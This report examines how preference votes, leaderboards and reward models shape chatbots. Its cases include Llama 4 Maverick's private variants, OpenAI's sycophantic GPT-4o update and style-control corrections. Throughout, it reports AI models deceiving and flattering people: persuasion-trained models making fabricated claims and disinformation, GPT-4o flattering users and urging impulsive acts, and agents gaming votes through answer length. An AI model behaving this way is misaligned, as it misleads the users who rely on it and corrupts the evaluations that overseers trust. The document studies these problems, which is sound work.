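Selecting replies by their predicted effect on the listener made the chatbot more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The same method added only about 0.6 points of persuasion to commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

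Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy itself made the replies persuasive by telling one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false, did predict persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, so about nine or ten were false. Under other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate, so about two were false.

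David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the trouble starts when a chatbot runs out of accurate evidence. "It has to start grasping at straws and making up claims," Rand said. If he is right, chatbots make false claims because they are pushed to make more claims. Preference votes may create similar pressure, since people tend to rate longer answers as more informative. But the researchers measured changes in political opinion, not approval of answers, and they instructed every model to persuade, so the figures don't apply directly to ordinary chatbots.

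El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, based on the choices those audiences made. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so disinformation on social media nearly tripled but could still be a small share of posts if it was rare at first. The dishonesty was an unintended result of training for persuasion, and it appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

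Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, without doing any training of their own. They believed the versions were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers' own persuasion training reduced accuracy by less. OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show whether human approval was responsible.

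## What happens when developers train and select on user votes

Most of the training experiments so far used simulated users or paid raters. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues completed the whole cycle with real voters in RSI Arena. People voted on a set of models, the developers received the votes and trained the models further, and new voters judged the results. The developers were AI agents, so the researchers could record nearly everything the agents did.

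### Ten models before and after the votes

Ten agents, each running on a different company's AI model, started from the same base model, which NVIDIA had released without chat training. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of processor time to turn it into a useful assistant. Visitors to an AI conference in San Francisco and to a public website then compared the resulting assistants as users do on Arena. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

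Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons in which its own model had taken part. It could see both answers and the vote, but nobody told it what voters seemed to like. The agents worked for up to three more days, and then people voted on the new models. NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model was the only model that stayed the same in both rounds, so Huang and colleagues measured progress by how far each model's rating was from that model's rating, after correcting for length and formatting.

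Eight of the ten models gained on the reference, and the median change across all ten was +28 points. The table shows five of them. The last column measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, so lower scores are safer.

| Agent that trained the model | Trained on its votes? | Median answer length (tokens) | Rating relative to the reference | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
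| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Yes | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | No | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, using answers it rewrote | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 1.0 → 1.2 |

The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points. In the first round, its answers were often very short, and a fifth had fewer than 150 characters. For the second round, the agent trained it on the winning answers from its comparisons, each repeated 60 times, along with a broad mix of other data. Its score on capability benchmarks rose by only 4 points, on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is the reference.

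Some of that gain was probably deserved, since a person who asks for an explanation and gets one line has good reason to vote for the other model. But the votes don't measure how much of the added text was correct. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model to write more. Another agent chose between versions using a reward model that, by its own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

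Answer length doesn't fully explain the results. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with answers of the same length, and GPT-6 Astra's model stayed level with the reference even though its answers became much shorter. Kimi K3's model gave longer answers and scored slightly lower. The agents also used the votes to find real faults, such as incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition. Huang and colleagues found no sign in the agents' recorded actions that any had tried to persuade voters or tamper with the voting.

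The correlation between changes in ratings and changes in benchmark scores was −0.19, but with only ten models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The median change in benchmark scores was also only 2 points. The largest drop, 18 points for MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model, came mostly from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read. The result shows that ratings can rise without much change in tested ability, but it doesn't rule out a modest link between the two.

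### What the study can say about the effect of votes

The same MiniMax-trained model had the most worrying safety result. Its harmful compliance score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its rating rose by 68 points. A model can therefore become less safe while its preference rating rises, which is a good reason to test safety separately. The result is not evidence that training on votes causes the harm, because the MiniMax agent trained on the model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems, not on its votes.

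Among the nine models whose agents did train on votes, compliance with harmful requests fell clearly in three and rose by no more than 0.5 points in any. Five of the nine improved on a test of honesty under pressure to lie. The agents' instructions did not mention safety in either round.

The MiniMax-trained model is the study's closest thing to a control, and it had the third-largest gain of the ten. This suggests that further training without votes can raise a rating a good deal. To measure what the votes added, the researchers would have needed a group of agents with the same extra time and computing power but no votes.

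The samples were also small, with 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second, and the reference joined the first round late. Its rating in that round had a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. Every model's gain depends on that one rating, so if it was 30 points too high by chance, all ten gains are 30 points too large. A median gain of 28 points could easily be due to such an error. The DeepSeek-trained model's gain is better supported, because that model also rose a lot relative to the other trained models.

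### Choosing the best of several variants

A developer can also benefit from votes without training on them, by testing several variants of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. Chance will raise some ratings and lower others, and the highest will be about 15 points too high on average.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the highest rating, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
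|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, so the number of votes usually matters more. When two models are evenly matched, a vote (counted as 1 or 0) has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one rating point changes the chance of winning by about 0.00144. With n votes, the standard error of a model's rating is therefore roughly

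0.5 / (0.00144 × √n) ≈ 347 / √n

That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 5.5 after 4,000. Four times as many votes halve the excess.

The same thing happens on tests with known answers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that software grades automatically. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the 173 models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

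Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. This can happen without cheating, because the model at the top of a noisy table is there partly by luck. Replacing votes with automatic tests wouldn't remove the problem.

New votes do remove the effect of luck, because a lucky variant is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. But variants usually also differ in how much people like them. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and the standard error is still 10. The highest-scoring of ten variants will then score about 49 points above the average one. About 5 of those points come from luck, and the other 44 are a real difference that will remain however many new votes are collected.

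"Real" here means only that voters do prefer the variant. Suppose ten variants each get 50 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 80% of each variant's right answers. The variants differ only in the share of their wrong answers that raters approve, which averages 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Average approval across all answers is 60%. The variant with the most convincing errors will typically have about 48% of its wrong answers approved and total approval of about 64%, so a developer with enough votes will choose it. Its approval will still be about 64% in a fresh set of votes. The developer has selected for persuasive mistakes without training on any votes, much as best-of-n selection can exploit a reward model's errors without changing the chatbot.

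### Llama 4 Maverick and Meta's private variants

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog in *llama 4*, mentioned an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1,417 on LMArena (now Arena). That rating put the experimental version in second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but Meta released a different version for download.

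LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

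The two versions of the product were about thirty places apart, and according to LMArena, the higher one had been optimised for the kind of preference it measures. This is strong evidence that a developer can tune a model for votes. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because the ranking doesn't measure which version made more mistakes. Many users may have sincerely preferred the chattier version, but people who saw its high rating and then downloaded a different model were misled.

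Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the weeks before the Llama 4 release. They found another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten private variants between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

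To see what developers could gain from private testing, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so LMArena was right to reply that the difference was statistical noise. But a developer could exploit that noise by publishing the higher-rated copy and withdrawing the other. In a second test, two different candidates for a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

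The two sides disagreed more sharply about a simulation. Singh and colleagues reported its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants were assumed to differ. It also distinguished picking a variant that scored well by luck from finding one that people really prefer, which it considers part of what a benchmark is for.

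LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from luck alone after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14, or a little less if some votes are ties, so LMArena's estimate is believable. A gain of 11 points is small compared with 100 points, but it is larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

The note doesn't show whether helping developers find the variant people prefer is harmless. That depends on why people prefer it, and in the example with ten equally accurate variants, they prefer it because its errors are more convincing. Willison made a related complaint about LMArena's first reply, which stressed that the site publishes only the released model's score. He thought the reply missed the point that developers could enter dozens of models and keep the failures private, so the site was encouraging them to game the ranking.

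### Access to voters' conversations

Private testing also gives a developer more data. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the site's rules, also let developers receive up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models.

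Singh and colleagues estimated how much such data helps by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with a different share from Arena conversations in each. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on an unrelated measure, MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

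| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena pointed out that a model judge chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that real voters would have agreed. The gain could also be harmless, because practice on the questions people ask should make a model better at answering them, and a multiple-choice test might not detect the improvement. Someone would have to grade the ArenaHard answers for correctness to know whether this explanation is right.

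Developers may also see some test questions in advance, even though LMArena emphasizes new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, LMArena promised to label a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. By April 2026, Arena was applying a similar label, "preliminary", to any model first tested in private, though its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* no longer specified how many new votes were required.

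The rules now also cover what happened with Maverick. A developer that wants a score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three. Arena has done neither, and developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle.

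### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with its own users in the same month, and this time the model reached the public. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of good advice. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

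OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users. Such tests track clicks on the same buttons, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The results were good, as were those of OpenAI's other evaluations, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.

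Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

This is the clearest commercial example of what critics mean by circular evaluation. The developer trained the model partly on user approval, then relied on user approval to clear it for release. A larger test of the same kind would probably have given the developer the same result and more confidence in it.

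The episode wasn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI's early view was that the combination may have caused the sycophancy. It thought the new reward had "likely" amplified the shift, partly by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't describe that main reward. If it came from paid annotators' comparisons, as is common, then annotators' preferences had been limiting the sycophancy that users' votes encouraged.

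User feedback also helped reveal the problem, and OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend after the launch. The small test had missed what became obvious within two days of wide use, perhaps because people enjoy a flattering answer at first but become irritated after repeated flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

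OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy before each launch, and to hold back a model if testers had serious concerns about its behaviour, even when the preference tests looked good.

### Why users reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used experiments on personal advice to measure how strongly people favour a model that agrees with them, which the GPT-4o case does not show. It also tested how often 11 models from that year agreed with users. In one test, the models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that each of these writers was in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

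In the more realistic of the two experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models did, and another to endorse them less often. In the other experiment, 804 people read one reply to a written scenario and answered as if they were the person in it.

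| What participants reported after the sycophantic version, compared with the other version | Written scenario | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. These effects remained after Cheng and colleagues controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they weren't limited to unusually vulnerable people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues write in its abstract that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

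These experiments show that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, at least in conversations about their own conflicts. The difference is modest, but under the formula from Shapira's group, strong optimisation could turn it into a large change in a model's behaviour. Thumbs-up data could plausibly have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery in this way, though OpenAI's other changes make this impossible to confirm.

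A quarrel between friends has no correct answer to check against, so the higher ratings aren't errors in the same sense as approving a false claim. Some participants may have been right to feel justified, since both versions of the chatbot were given only one side of the story. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised. The results for the models apply to 2025 systems, and newer ones may behave differently.

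The experiments resemble thumbs-up ratings more closely than Arena votes, because each participant saw only one version of the chatbot. An Arena voter who sees a flattering answer beside a frank one might notice the flattery and vote against it, or enjoy it and vote for it. Cheng and colleagues did not test side-by-side comparisons, so the size of flattery's advantage could be quite different there.

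## Whether length and style effects can be corrected for

Critics of preference votes accept that an evaluator who can measure a bias can subtract it. Arena does this for length and formatting, so defenders of votes can concede that people favour long, tidy answers and still trust the ranking, provided the correction removes that advantage. A developer would then gain no rating points by padding a model's answers. The correction also needs no experts or known answers, only the votes Arena already has.

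### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the correction to explain two puzzles in the Chatbot Arena ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. The method has four steps:

1. Software counts the tokens, headers, list items and bold passages in both answers.
2. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total, (A − B) / (A + B). An answer of 520 tokens gets only 0.02 against one of 500, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.
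3. It rescales these figures so that 1 means one standard deviation across all votes.
4. It fits the Bradley–Terry scores together with one extra number per feature, which measures how strongly that feature goes with winning.

With the numbers that LMSYS estimated in 2024, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S))

S = score A − score B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

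One unit of S is about 174 points on Arena's scale. The fit can separate the effect of style from the effect of the model because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more than usual when their answers are unusually long compared with the opponent's, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

Suppose model B's score is 0.15 higher than model A's, but A's answers are one standard deviation higher than B's on each of the four style features. The style terms add up to 0.323, so S is 0.173 and A should win 54% of the time. A fit without the style terms would put A about 30 points ahead. Style control publishes only the models' scores, which put B 26 points ahead. That lead means B should win 54% of comparisons in which the two answers match in style.

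LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with different features included:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length clearly had the largest effect. One standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The estimated effect of lists more than triples when length is left out of the fit, because long answers usually contain more lists and the estimate then includes part of the effect of length.

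With the full correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Formatting affected Opus's rank more than length did. Correcting for formatting alone lifted it to 8th, while correcting for length alone lifted it only to 14th. The leading model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

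### Adding tone and emojis

Two answers can match in length and layout and still differ in friendliness. In 2025, Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of responses into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and added tone and emoji count to the fit. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative.

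Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%. Arena attributes this to some users jokingly asking a chatbot to insult them and preferring the one that does it well. In those cases the user asked for the tone, so a correction that treats tone as separate from quality misjudges the responses.

The experimental Llama 4 Maverick had placed second with long, emoji-filled answers. Under this control, it dropped, as did Grok 3, while Claude 3.7, which writes more plainly, rose. In Maverick's case, a well-known example of tuning for votes, the correction moved the ranking in the direction critics wanted.

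Arena's default text ranking has used style control since May 2025, but in August 2025 Arena removed it from the search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently in search.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval and its circular test

Any correction will change a ranking, but it is much harder to show that the new ranking is better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) made an influential early attempt in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a few months before Arena's. They set out to fix a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 fixed requests with those of a baseline, which was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

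The test was easy to game. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and how hard the request was for the baseline. The length term levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. The paper then set the length difference to zero and recalculated every win rate. After this correction, the baseline model's results ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, so most of the reward for verbosity had been removed.

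To show that its length-corrected ranking is more accurate, "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares it with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an improvement that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The paper calls Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledges that Arena's users may respond to surface features and overlook factual errors.

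This test was itself circular. It shows that the correction made a model judge agree more closely with voters, probably because the judge had favoured length even more than they did, but it can't show that the voters were right. The votes used as the standard had not been corrected for length. LMSYS began correcting Arena's ranking for length later that year, using an adapted version of this method.

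Dubois and colleagues also noticed that a developer could abuse a length correction. If a model cut its answers short whenever it was likely to do badly, its losses would coincide with short answers, and the fit would attribute them to length. To limit this, they penalised the fit for relying on the length term. Developers can still optimise against a corrected score, just as they can against an uncorrected one.

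### The French votes

The best recent evidence on whether style control improves a ranking comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on 116 models and compared the style-controlled rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes.

They measured more features than Arena does, including vocabulary variety, the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for an answer that exceeded its rival by one standard deviation on a feature. The last column uses the 127,092 votes for which they had every measurement.

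| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

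These effects are small for any single vote. Raising the odds by 19% turns an even match into a 54% chance of winning, and raising them by 11% turns it into a 53% chance. But a model that uses a lot of bold text gets the advantage in most of its comparisons, so the effect on the ranking is large. Correcting for everything in the last column moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

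Bold text is associated with winning in every column, but its estimated effect falls by more than half from the first column to the last. These votes alone can't establish which estimate is the effect of bold text itself. The number of points a model loses for its formatting therefore depends on which features the evaluator chooses.

If style control removes a bias and leaves substance, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated rank correlations with seven such measures:

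| Capability benchmark | Models compared | Uncorrected ranking | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
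| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Correcting for formatting lowered the agreement with all seven benchmarks. None of the differences is statistically decisive, and the seven results are not independent evidence, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and every comparison uses the same votes. Together, the results suggest that the correction brought no detectable improvement. The corrected ranking did agree slightly better with Arena's rankings, but those are also based on votes.

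The benchmarks also test harder and more technical work than most French users asked for. In a rough classification, explanations were by far the largest group of requests. A corrected ranking could therefore better predict which models explain things well without agreeing more closely with FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Compar:IA applies style control by default on its public site. On 27 July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Most people who follow AI would find the corrected order more believable, but they would be judging it by what they already thought of the two models. The Epoch comparison, the broadest of the seven, can't be used to check the order because it included neither model. Zilinskas, who works at Compar:IA, and the other two researchers recommend publishing both rankings side by side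 so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the correction.

### Padding or completeness

A plausible explanation for the disappointing benchmark results is that a correction for length subtracts the same number of points whether an answer is longer because it repeats itself or because it includes a step that the other answer lacks. LMSYS had already raised this explanation in 2024, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

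Imagine two sites where the longer answer wins 56% of the time. On the first, voters simply like long answers. On the second, voters don't care about length, but 30% of the longer answers contain something useful that the shorter ones lack. Voters choose those answers 70% of the time and otherwise split evenly, so the longer answer wins

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56

The estimated effect of length on votes would be about the same on both sites. Subtracting it would remove a bias on the first site but penalise models for being useful on the second. Collecting more votes wouldn't solve this identification problem, which also affects total approval.

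In the question about 1,003, for example, a third model that went on to try 17 would get the right answer, but its response would be even longer than the one from the model that stopped too early. Style control would deduct points from both long answers, and slightly more from the correct one.

The vote data suggest that length is at least partly a sign of completeness. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning in comparisons with shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds in comparisons with longer answers. We would expect this pattern if short answers often leave something out and long ones rarely do. In RSI Arena, one model kept its rating after its answers became much shorter, so voters there can't have been rewarding length alone.

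Bold text looks more like a shortcut voters use to judge responses. In the French data, its advantage was 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several. The advantage of varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, hardly changed. Voters may rely on visible structure until they have seen more of what a model can do. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because users decide for themselves whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

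### Changing the style while keeping the content

An experiment could settle much of this. Arena could show half of the voters an answer with its bold text and the rest the same answer without it. Any difference in votes would be an effect of the bold text. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

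The closest substitute is a study with paid raters, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), in which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Three raters compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that most side effects of rewriting would cancel out.

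The models in the study preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, even though the content hardly changed, and people preferred it about as often as the reward models did. Across the five features, the average correlation with people's choices was slightly negative, at −0.12. Since people liked lists, they must have disliked some of the other features. People chose the flattering version about half of the time, while the model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

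This supports treating lists as a matter of presentation and makes it less likely that people generally prefer padded answers. Wu and Aji's crowd workers did prefer correct answers of 100 words to those of 50, but the longer answers probably also contained more information.

The raters in this experiment were more attentive than most voters, though. They had instructions to look closely at content and formatting, and had to justify each choice in writing. It is also hard to make an answer longer without adding information. In one of the study's examples, the padded version of a sentence about exercise adds that people should do it for at least 30 minutes a day.

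### Citations that don't support the claim

People take citations as evidence that a statement is true, unlike length and formatting, which are harmless in themselves. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and added the number of citations to the same kind of formula. Answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal one would have a 55% chance of winning.

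They then had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and classify each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters favored responses with irrelevant citations almost as much as those with supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

The obvious explanation is that voters count citations without opening them, but the data are only correlational, and an answer with many loosely related sources may also cover more ground. Voters on the site did respond to substance in another test. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text arena and hid the citations. Voters had no preference overall, but on factual questions they favoured the version with search.

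Expert readers seem to treat citations differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site for scientific questions, where researchers vote. They preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also affected their votes less, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.334 in Search Arena.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. It separates the number of citations from their variety and measures how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. In this analysis, length no longer had a significant effect. Researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources, but each standard deviation increase in the total number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

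Length may have lost its effect because Hou and colleagues measured the extra content directly, which would be consistent with the view that length is often a proxy for completeness. They also changed other parts of the analysis, so the result suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it. It does show that a feature can look like an advantage in one fit and a disadvantage in another, depending on which other features the evaluator includes.

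An evaluator could make style control adjust for the number of citations, but this would penalize good and fake sourcing alike. To penalize only fake sourcing, a person or a program has to open the sources. Miroyan and colleagues could do this for only a small part of their data.

### The same preferences in reward models

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change what developers train on. If a reward model favours lists, RLHF will produce a chatbot that writes lists, even if Arena later adjusts its scores for them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. The paper points out that a model can usually change its format more easily than it can improve its answers.

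Very little biased data is enough to make a reward model prefer formatted responses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added training pairs in which a formatted response was labelled better than an otherwise identical plain one. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs with lists 1.4%. A standard reward model trained on this data preferred bold versions 89.0% of the time and versions with lists 92.5% of the time.

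Reward models can also exaggerate what people like. In a popular training set, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models trained on this set preferred jargon and vague answers much more than people did. The five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

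Unlike Arena, developers can test a correction on answers they know to be right or wrong. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a benchmark for this called RM-Bench. It presents a right and a wrong answer to the same question, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. In the hard cases, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that judges by appearance will choose it.

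Corrections do help on this test. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of a reward model's internal activity that respond to formatting and suppressing them. Accuracy on the hard cases rose by 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points in six reward models, with little loss elsewhere. This is much better evidence than a higher correlation with votes, because the benchmark's correct answers are set in advance.

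A correction can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the correct solution. An older model favoured long solutions, but several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, more often chose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained reward models on pairs that penalised each feature. The models' disagreement with people fell for length, jargon and vagueness but rose slightly for lists and flattery.

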